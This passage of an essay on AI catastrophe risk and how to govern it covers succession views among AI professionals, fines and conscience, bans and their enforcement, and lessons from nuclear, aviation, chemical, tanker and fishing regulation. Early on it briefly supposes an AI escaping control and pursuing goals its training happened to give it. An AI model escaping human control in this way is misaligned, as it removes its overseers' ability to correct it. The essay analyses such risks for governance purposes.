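Hendrycks cites estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because AI would be fitter to survive. These figures are Critch's impressions, not poll results, but some prominent people have expressed such views openly. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that "we should not resist succession". David Krueger told a Canadian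 parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. He mentioned this after two more familiar motives, money and the belief that someone else will build AI anyway.

Much of Hendrycks's evidence about particular companies consists of personal ties to effective altruism, a movement influenced by utilitarian ideas. Such ties are weak evidence of how anyone would choose. He concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, and that they may prefer a compromise. He mentions one from a paper by Shulman and Bostrom, where AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get the rest. He fears that the compromise may not be available, and that these people would then take a risk with human survival that the public would refuse.

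This is a flawed explanation of why someone would be reckless now. An AI that escapes control is unlikely to fill the universe with happiness, because it would pursue whatever goals its training happened to give it. If someone values a happy AI future at a thousand human ones, raising its chances from 50 to 60 per cent is worth a hundred human futures to him, so he should be more patient than other developers. The danger Hendrycks describes would come later, once such a person trusted the AI's values more than the voters'.

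Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the debate draws the wrong distinction. Many technologists who reject replacement by AI still want "posthumans" to supplant our species, as long as these are transformed versions of themselves, such as minds uploaded to computers. They might see the end of biological humanity as a form of survival, and so have a selfish reason to welcome it.

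How dangerous such people are depends on how many others have to agree with them. If Critch's 10 per cent is right, a group of nine AI professionals picked at random has a 61 per cent chance of including at least one who is comfortable with replacement, but less than a 0.1 per cent chance of having a majority who are. Companies don't pick their leaders at random, and like-minded people hire each other. Still, a rule that no small group can release a powerful system alone would guard against both utilitarians and misanthropes, without anyone having to find out what they believe.

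### When a fine weakens conscience

Most people don't need a threat to keep them from endangering others. In 1998 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested how a fine affects this kind of restraint at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, and if they were late, a teacher had to stay behind.

For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks late arrivals roughly doubled at the six centres, with no similar rise at the other four. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late at the higher rate until the study ended about a month later.

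In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine made it a service they could buy. On this account, dropping the fine made the service free, but parents didn't go back to seeing it as a kindness. Another possible explanation, which depends less on morals, is that parents hadn't known how the centre would respond to repeated lateness. When the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst penalty was 10 shekels.

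Ten centres in one city is a small sample, and the fine was low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter charged. In another of their experiments, the size of the payment mattered. Students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test, and those who got no extra pay for correct answers averaged about 28 correct. Those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23, and those paid a whole shekel averaged nearly 35.

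Larger payments can backfire too. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository nearby, and 51 per cent said yes. When the researchers added an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, the share fell to 25 per cent. Yet a 2013 review found that 18 of the 19 rewards for giving blood tested in the field increased donations, though blood donation had long been the standard example of a gift that money would spoil. After a publicity campaign, Ireland put a 15-cent tax on plastic bags in 2002, and shoppers cut their use by more than 90 per cent. The tax seems to have strengthened the feeling that taking a bag was wrong.

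The economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that incentives sometimes weakened people's moral motives and sometimes strengthened them. Incentives did more harm when people took them as a sign that whoever set them was selfish or distrustful, or when they made a moral choice look like a business one. A fine is less likely to backfire when people understand it as a message that the behavior is wrong.

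For dangerous research, this makes small fines the worst option. Suppose an experiment's career benefit is worth $55,000 to a scientist, but her unease about the danger is equivalent to a $60,000 loss, so she doesn't do it. A $20,000 fine that halves her unease would reduce the total deterrent to $50,000, and she would go ahead. An $80,000 fine would stop her even if it eliminated her unease. The charges that Farquhar and colleagues propose for pathogen research, which can reach $1 million for a single experiment, are probably large enough to avoid this problem.

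Conscience matters most when violations are too hard to detect for fines to work. A scientist may be the only person who knows that her freezer failed or that her student skipped a safety step, and if she has come to think of risk as something the laboratory pays for, she has less reason to speak up. This concern applies to companies too, because their employees have consciences even though the company doesn't. The Haifa result is also a reason not to try a token fine as an experiment, since the old restraint may not return when the experiment ends.

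### Surviving without flourishing

Even if incentives worked perfectly and humanity avoided every catastrophe, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues, most of what matters could still go wrong. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, he treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive this century multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. He measures how good it will be against the best future we could realistically achieve.

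His illustration assumes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future only 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing all the danger would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, but with the future still only a tenth as good as it could be, the expected gain is 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible, without changing the risk, would gain 80 per cent of the missing 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, and falls to 4 if a surviving future would be half as good as possible.

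The low figure comes from the idea that a great future is a narrow target. A society might get many things right and still lose most of the value, because mistakes compound. If the future's value were the product of five features, and each reached 60 per cent of its potential, the future would be about 8 per cent as good as it could be. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point to ongoing moral catastrophes as a reason to think that a comfortable society can be badly mistaken.

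Self-interest does little to correct such mistakes. People bargaining for their own benefit have a reason to treat each other well, but not those who have nothing to offer them. Slavery lasted for centuries alongside flourishing trade because slaves had no say in the bargaining. Animals and people who aren't born yet have no say today. If future computers contain minds that can suffer, the computers' owners may profit from ignoring that suffering.

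Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether trade could make the future go well if only a few people aimed at what is best. It could help a surprising amount if those few wanted different things from everyone else. Suppose 100 people own equal shares of everything humanity could ever reach. One per cent of it is nearby, and the rest is so far away that nobody will use it for thousands of years. Ninety-nine people are selfish and care only about the nearby part. The hundredth wants to do as much good as possible and doesn't mind when. She trades her share of the nearby resources for everyone else's share of the distant ones. Each of the others gets about 1 per cent more of what they care about, and she controls 99 per cent of the total.

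The bargain gets much worse for her if somebody else wants the distant resources, perhaps to build monuments or spread a religion, because a rival with equal means would take half of them. The bargain fails if one person or government has seized everything and has no need to trade, which is one reason MacAskill wants to prevent extreme concentrations of power.

Threats are another obstacle. Someone could threaten to create suffering unless a person who hates it pays, and might sometimes carry out the threat to be believed. MacAskill guesses that suffering should count four to ten times as much as an equal amount of happiness. If 5 per cent of all resources went into carrying out threats and 95 per cent into happiness, the future would lose a quarter of its value at the lower weight and more than half at the higher.

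MacAskill admits he doesn't know how much anyone can do about this now, and calls that uncertainty the strongest argument against his view. People alive today would be delighted with many futures that he scores at 10 per cent. He expects them to put much more effort into survival, which they want for themselves, than into the quality of the future, so he thinks quality is the more neglected problem.

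MacAskill is right that the desire to survive is strong, but he is too quick to infer that it will protect us. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he writes that for existential risk to be high, "some truly major failure of rationality" must be going on, because people so badly want to live. Yet Tan's racers still race, even though they want to live and calculate correctly.

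### Forbidding some acts outright

Many people conclude that the law should forbid the most dangerous acts rather than put a price on them. The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in 1984. A price is what people pay to do something the law allows, whereas a sanction punishes them for doing something it forbids. Prices suit cases where officials can measure the harm but don't know the right amount of the activity. A prohibition makes more sense when they can tell which conduct is wrong but can't measure the harm.

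Extinction risk is hard to measure. In Weil's punitive damages example, the expected harm could be anywhere from $8 billion to $800 billion, depending on which expert is right. If the system is worth $50 billion, banning it would lose $42 billion in net benefit if the low estimate is right, while allowing it would do $750 billion in net harm if the high estimate is right. A ban is the better choice if the high estimate has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being right. A charge based on the average of the estimates would often stop the same project, but only if the government was willing to set it that high and the company couldn't escape it through bankruptcy.

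A recent survey of AI experts supports the view that the people most vulnerable to AI's risks are not those most responsible for addressing them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Among the risks the survey listed as most severe, the highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical precautions, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10 per cent. The experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for addressing the risks.

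A "catastrophe" in this survey could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, less than Hurricane Katrina caused, so the results can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. The risks overlap a great deal, so the implied chance is lower, but the panel was clearly alarmed. It was not choosing between bans and prices, and liability and insurance are also meant to correct the mismatch it identified.

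Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that if Congress doesn't act on AI, the American states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence now, without waiting for another warning shot. Senator Sanders has backed a bill to do this, but Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit.

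The arguments in this section don't support a ban equally well. A statute won't deter people who don't fear death, so the law has to control access to materials and equipment to stop them. The evidence on conscience favours a clear prohibition over a small fine. The argument about flourishing supports a ban least, because the voters who would write the law have the same blind spots as the traders. MacAskill warns against committing to any narrow vision of the future, and would prefer laws that keep options open and commitments that expire.

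### Who would enforce the ban

A ban still needs incentives, because somebody has to enforce it. Suppose a company would gain $50 billion from a forbidden training run and has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $500 billion, which is more than most companies could pay. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015 and is still one of the largest carmakers, as *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* points out. Prison would frighten executives more than a fine on shareholders, but only if prosecutors could show who gave the order.

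Officials have interests of their own. An inspector who blocks a harmless system will hear from the company, its investors and perhaps her minister, but if she passes one with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, she will almost certainly never hear about it again. She may also hope to work for the industry one day, and she often knows less than the people she inspects. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that lawmakers concentrate too much on the content of rules and too little on the infrastructure for making and applying them, such as registers of frontier models and autonomous agents. Without a register, an inspector might not know that a system exists.

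States are even harder to hold to a ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then built the largest programme ever to make them. Bostrom notes that even a government with perfect control over its own territory might refuse to join an agreement, or might itself have a reason to strike first. He sees this as an argument for much stronger global governance, though he says little in the paper about how to get it or how dangerous it could become.

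A well-designed ban can at least reduce the number of people whose incentives have to be right. Krueger told the Canadian committee that computer chips were a key place to intervene, because nobody could continue the race at anything like its present pace without huge numbers of them. Governments can watch a few chip makers and data centres more easily than every programmer who might misuse their products, and could threaten the companies with the loss of a very profitable business.

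Governments can also pay people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. At 10 per cent, an employee who exposed a forbidden training run could receive $100 million from a $1 billion penalty, far more than the $5 million of stock that gave the safety researcher a reason to keep quiet. If the day-care and intelligence-test results carry over, a token reward might be worse than none, because it could discourage employees who would have come forward for free.

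## Evidence from industries: nuclear power, aviation, chemicals, oil shipping and fishing

Officials who enforce a ban on a dangerous technology often know less about it than the people they inspect. American nuclear companies avoided this problem by inspecting one another. This was in their own interest, because an accident at one plant could close all the others. Airlines, chemical makers, tanker owners and fishing fleets have faced similar conflicts between private profit and shared safety, with mixed results.

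### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

A power company that skimps on reactor maintenance keeps the savings, while the people who live nearby bear much of the risk. Other power companies are also at risk. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Most of the damage stayed inside the plant, but the public reaction kept the whole American industry from expanding for more than thirty years. The companies learned that any of them could lose its reactors through another's carelessness, however well it ran them. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes how the accident led them to police themselves.

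In December 1979 nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied it as a possible model for oil drillers. INPO sends about 20 inspectors to each site every two years. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other power companies for that one inspection. They study the plant's data for two weeks, spend two weeks on site, and then work on their report for another week or two. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

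Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and gives them the grade for every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. When the commission described the system, there were 26 chief executives. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and between 10 and 15 per cent got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 means the plant shuts down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

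Bad grades also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage to its members' own plants and charges less to sites with good INPO grades. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must carry at least $1.06 billion of this cover, and only NEIL sells it. NEIL would probably drop a company that left INPO, and the company could then lose the right to run its reactors. Members also have a financial stake in one another's conduct, because NEIL may charge each of them up to ten times its annual premium after large losses, though Captive International (2019) reported that it had never done so.

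The first major test of INPO's power was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where its inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including staff asleep on the job. INPO pressed the owner for years to fix them before the government regulator ordered the plant to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. This outcome required both INPO's knowledge of the problems and the regulator's power to stop the plant.

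Over three decades the industry had fewer emergency shutdowns, and the commission reports that its rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and companies could sell more electricity by preventing breakdowns. Every company joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that some inspectors were too trusting and that INPO depends on the industry for its money. INPO keeps its grades secret, so the public can't check them.

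The US Navy achieved something similar without any profit motive. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost a submarine to causes other than combat about once every three years. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up a certification system called SUBSAFE, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. The manager responsible for a ship's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces the rules. This keeps decisions about what is safe away from the person with the strongest reason to cut corners, without requiring anyone's motives to change.

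### Shared liability and its limits

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs what American reactor owners owe the public after an accident. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the owner's insurance pays the first $500 million. All 95 reactors in the scheme then share the rest equally, up to about $158 million each, plus a possible surcharge of 5 per cent. Congress decides what to do about anything beyond that. For an accident at one reactor, the bill would fall like this:

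| Harm to the public | The site's insurers pay | Each of the 95 reactors pays | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million (Three Mile Island) | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $90 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $73.7 billion |

The owner of the reactor that failed pays the same share as the owner of the best-run reactor in the country. In the $10 billion accident, a company with a single reactor would pay about 1 per cent of the damages, so this payment gives it little reason to be careful. The owners of the other 94 reactors would pay nearly all the rest, so they have a strong reason to monitor it. The proposed mutual insurer for AI developers would need the same combination of shared losses and inspection. A careless reactor owner also stands to lose the plant.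 Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, far more than the claims from the public.

Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy. In the last row of the table, the industry pays only 18 per cent of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service says the limit would be higher, at $47.8 billion, for an accident involving three reactors, like the one at Fukushima in 2011. Damages in Japan were more than $90 billion. Supporters answer that victims get their money quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and some families sent back what they hadn't spent.

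The industry's share has grown since 1987, when the Act required only about $660 million of cover (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so nobody knows whether the companies would pay the later instalments without disputing them, or whether Congress would make up the difference.

### What happened when reactors had to compete

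From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and may have got better, although many people had expected the new owners to cut corners. These reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation, even though the plants were producing more electricity.

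Hausman suspects that the new owners were trying to avoid shutdowns. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 on each megawatt-hour, a month's shutdown costs its owner about $22 million. A regulated utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose from a shutdown. Preventing ordinary faults is therefore both safer and more profitable, provided that a regulator is willing to close an unsafe plant.

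The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods, and found a much weaker effect on unplanned shutdowns. The effect disappeared when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is weak, but neither study gives much support to the original fear that it would make them less safe.

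None of these measures captures the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophic one, which is reasonable but unproven. She also warns that the incentive might fade when a plant is about to close, because its owner has few future profits to protect. A company that expects to win a race to AGI within a year or two might similarly have little interest in revenue from its present products.

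### Aviation and the price of a crash

In the 1950s American aviation had 14 or 15 major accidents a year, and only one American in five was willing to fly. Airlines could save money by cutting maintenance and training, and passengers had no way to judge the effect on safety. But airlines could not hide a crash, and crashes killed customers as well as crew. Aircraft makers and airlines could not build a mass market until people stopped being afraid to fly.

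By 1991 there were four or five major accidents a year, although the number of flights had grown ten- to twentyfold. Accidents per flight had therefore fallen by about 97 or 98 per cent. Market pressure might explain the fall, since an airline should lose customers after a fatal accident, and two economists tested whether this happens.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, looked at bookings and share prices after crashes. Before 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes, crashes had little or no effect on demand, and the evidence of an effect after 1978 was weak. Shareholders lost money, but very little compared with the total harm. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average loss as $4.5 million. Even tripled to allow for inflation, that is about $13.5 million, not much more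 than the value of one statistical life, and a single crash can kill hundreds of people.

Insurance explains part of the gap. It covers most of the direct costs of a crash, and Moses and Savage note that premiums usually depended on the whole industry's safety record, so a careless airline paid little more than a careful one. Passengers also tended to see crashes as bad luck and soon came back.

Aircraft makers lose more, at least when people blame the aircraft. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found an average loss of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and attributed part of it to the market instead of to lawsuits or regulators. *Market forces and airline safety* (Scheraga and Ornstein) found large movements in airlines' share prices after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that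 they gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

The end of fare controls gave airlines a new reason to cut costs, but the accident rate for large American jet carriers was 36 per cent lower in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Moses and Savage also found reports of less experienced pilots, postponed repairs and pressure on captains to accept aircraft with faulty equipment. Passengers on small commuter airlines, which took over some routes from the jets, faced more than three times the risk of death per trip than passengers on the jets. Newer jets needed less maintenance, which may be why accidents fell while some precautions got worse. Because better technology could have hidden some of the damage, the lower accident rate does not show that competition was harmless.

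### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Some of the improvement came from sharing information about mistakes. In 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

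The government responded by setting up a confidential reporting system in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, which gives pilots a self-interested reason to report. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

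Farquhar and colleagues foresaw this problem for laboratories, which might hide near misses if reporting one raised their premiums. Aviation solved it by separating the people who collect the lessons from the people who impose penalties. However, such reports are not useful for ranking airlines. Moses and Savage warn that carriers differ in how readily they report minor incidents, so the one with the most reports may simply be the most honest.

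Flying is now very safe. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted four fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2025, about one for every 9 million departures. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts differently and recorded eight fatal accidents. It put the rate of all accidents at 1.32 per million flights, slightly worse than the five-year average of 1.27. Progress is harder to see when so few accidents remain. ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387, 260 of them in one accident.

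### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed 346 people. In both cases, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The pilots' manuals didn't mention the software.

Boeing was competing with Airbus, which had already begun selling a more efficient rival. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Drawing attention to the new software would have risked making the training necessary. The regulator had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, a practice the Deepwater Horizon commission had earlier praised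 as a good way for government and industry to share experts.

Governments grounded the aircraft after the second crash. The US grounding lasted 20 months, and the groundings cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. That is more than a thousand times the average shareholder loss in the older study, so the market and the law can punish a manufacturer severely, but the punishment came too late to change the design. In late 2018, after the first crash, an internal analysis by the regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the aircraft kept flying.

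After the crashes, the Cato Institute warned that regulators would overreact, and that stricter rules could cause deaths by raising fares and leading more people to drive, which is much more dangerous. This is a fair argument against costly rules with small benefits, but it has little force against fixing the fault that caused these crashes, because the aircraft already carried a second sensor that the software could have checked.

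The $20 billion loss did not end carelessness at Boeing either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. A large penalty gives a company's owners a reason to want safety, but that incentive may never reach a factory worker under pressure to finish an aircraft.

### Chemicals and the weakness of voluntary codes

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and the American public blamed the whole chemical industry. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The companies' own polls showed that few people could tell one firm from another, so chemical makers, like the nuclear companies, were harmed by each other's failures.

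In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt a programme called Responsible Care. It had six codes and more than 100 recommended practices, on matters ranging from preventing pollution to emergency planning. But the codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company judged its own progress, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

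In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using public records of toxic emissions adjusted for how dangerous each chemical was. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period studied, so a member could truthfully report large cuts that it would probably have made anyway.

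Companies choose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. Members may have had harder problems to solve, or may have reported their emissions more honestly. King and Lenox's most cautious estimate, which compared each firm with itself over time, showed no clear effect in either direction, but it depended on the few companies that joined or left.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from the reasons for joining. They looked at circumstances that made membership more attractive to a company without affecting the plant under study. For example, if local politics forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but pollution at its Louisiana plant should stay the same. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce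 pollution per employee. Some of their estimates showed toxicity-weighted air pollution rising by 7 to 9 per cent, and their later work estimated that total pollution rose by about 16 per cent.

It is easier to believe that the programme did nothing than that it made companies dirtier. Membership may have led to the increase by protecting companies from suspicion. King and Lenox describe it as a smoke screen that makes good and bad companies look alike. The Cato Institute says more bluntly that the association wanted to discourage new regulation. Under either explanation, the companies were protecting their reputation, which they could do by changing public opinion without changing their emissions.

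Both studies measured routine pollution, not the risk of another Bhopal. A company might have improved its emergency planning and made its tanks safer while emitting as much as before. The studies also cover a period before the association began to require outside certification in the 2000s, so their findings apply to the program without it.

King and Lenox cite Rees's explanation of why nuclear companies did better than chemical companies. There were fewer of them, and regulation limited competition between them. A government regulator could also shut their plants. INPO twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and the regulator closed one. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care faced only the disappointment of its peers at a meeting.

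### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. At about $20 a barrel, the lost oil was worth only $5 million. The cleanup cost Exxon about $2.1 billion, and its settlement with the federal and Alaskan governments added $1 billion. A jury also awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court cut to $507.5 million in 2008.

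Exxon could afford this, but many tankers belonged to small companies with a single ship and few other assets. Such an owner is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay large damages, so it has little reason to pay for a stronger hull that mainly protects somebody else's coast. Federal water pollution law had also limited most tanker owners' liability for cleanup to $150 per ton of the ship's size, or $15 million for a 100,000-ton ship.

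The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised that limit to $1,200 per ton, or $120 million for the same ship. It removed the limit for gross negligence or for breaking federal safety rules, and left states free to demand more. Before a tanker could enter an American port, its owner had to prove that it or a guarantor could pay. A tax on oil paid into a fund for damage that the owner didn't cover. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls and gave older ships until 2015 at the latest to comply or stay out of American waters.

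The mutual clubs that insured most of the world's tankers refused to provide the guarantees, and people in the industry warned that oil imports would stop when the rule took effect at the end of 1994. New specialist companies provided the guarantees instead, and tankers kept delivering oil. This is an encouraging precedent for compulsory AI insurance now that ordinary insurers are excluding AI. But the guarantors knew the most they could lose on each ship and had decades of spills to study.

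Large spills have become rare. The tanker owners' pollution federation counts those of more than 700 tonnes worldwide:

| Decade | Large tanker spills a year, on average |
|---|---|
| 1970s | About 25 |
| 1980s | About 9 |
| 1990s | About 8 |
| 2000s | About 3 |
| 2010s | Fewer than 2 |

The biggest drop in spills came before the Act. International rules from the 1970s had improved tanker design and operation, navigation was improving, and ships carried less oil in the early 1980s. Later declines also followed new European rules, adopted after two large spills off France and Spain. The American law probably helped, since owners who wanted access to American ports had to build better ships, but we can't tell how much from worldwide figures.

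The evidence for double hulls is more direct. Yip, Talley and Jin studied American accidents from 2001 to 2008 and estimated that a double hull reduced the size of a spill by 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for barges. Liability may have made crews more careful, but a double hull reduces spills even when crews are careless.

The industry did not apply the lesson to its other dangers. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that companies and officials had concentrated on tankers and done too little about deepwater wells. When BP's well blew out in 2010, there were no meaningful federal rules on how to cement a well or test the cement. The oil industry's main trade association had resisted for years a requirement that every company have a full safety management system, although many of the same companies already worked under such rules in the North Sea. The commission thought drillers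 could learn from INPO, but saw two difficulties that AI developers would also raise. Drillers use a greater variety of technology than nuclear companies do, and an inspector from a rival might learn their trade secrets.

### Fishing and the right to a share

Fish left in the sea can breed, but the crew that leaves them has no claim on their young, so each crew catches what it can. If the government limits the total catch and closes the season when the fleet reaches that limit, crews race to catch fish before it closes. In Alaska's halibut fishery before 1995, the season lasted only a few days a year, and crews went out whatever the weather.

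A catch share gives each holder a fixed percentage of the total catch, which the government still sets. A boat with 1 per cent can take its fish whenever it likes, so it has no reason to race other boats. The holder can usually sell the share, and its price depends on how many fish buyers expect there to be in future.

Suppose a fishery earns $100 million a year. Cutting the catch by a fifth for five years would let the stock recover, and the fishery could then earn $120 million every year after that. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the cut costs $87 million and the recovery is worth $313 million. The owner of a 1 per cent share gains about $2.3 million, and should vote for the cut. Without shares, the same person gives up fish now with no guarantee of catching any later.

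In 2008 Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham tested this using records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its earlier peak. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares in 1970, 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003, compared with 27 per cent without them.

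Governments don't choose fisheries for catch shares at random. Rich countries with good scientists adopt them more readily, and may choose fisheries that are already well run. Costello and colleagues compared similar fisheries and still found a benefit. A more serious problem is that catch is an imperfect measure of the number of fish, because when a government tightens the limit, the catch falls while the stock recovers.

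Michael Melnychuk and colleagues addressed both problems in 2012 by comparing 345 fish stocks with the targets that managers had set for them. The important comparison was with fisheries that had a limit on the total catch but no individual shares:

| How managers controlled fishing | Stocks fished too heavily |
|---|---|
| Limits on boats, gear or days at sea | 41% |
| A limit on the total catch | 13% |
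| A limit on the total catch, divided into shares | 9% |

Most of the difference came from the limit on the catch. Shares kept catches closer to the limit from year to year, but neither the shares nor the limit had a detectable effect on the size of fish stocks. Costello and colleagues may have credited private ownership with some of the benefit of a government rule. Shares still give their holders less reason to fight that rule.

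Catch shares also seem to make fishing less dangerous. Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz studied sablefish crews on the American west coast and found that the rate at which boats set out on very windy days fell by 79 per cent after the shares ended the race to fish. Crews already had reason to avoid dangerous weather, but under the old rules those that waited for calm weather lost fish to those that didn't. This is probably the clearest case of ending a race by changing what each participant gains or loses by waiting.

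Ownership protects a resource only if keeping it pays better than using it up. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a sole owner may find it profitable to fish a slow-growing species to extinction, even with no competitors and no errors in the owner's calculations. If a fish stock worth $100 million grows by 2 per cent a year, it yields $2 million a year. Selling all the fish and investing the money at 5 per cent would yield $5 million. Humanity's long-run future is also a very slow-growing asset, and nobody owns a share in most of it.

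### The conditions behind the successes

The industries that improved most had accidents that people could see and learn from, and investigators could usually find out who was responsible. Survivors could then make those responsible pay for the harm, and a regulator could stop those who refused to change. Fishing had no single great disaster, but falling catches and overloaded boats were a similar warning. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began after a terrible accident but left out the checks and penalties.

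| Case | Visible failures to learn from | Who could be held responsible | What survivors could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Many small faults, few serious accidents | The plant's owner | Raise premiums, remove managers, close the plant |
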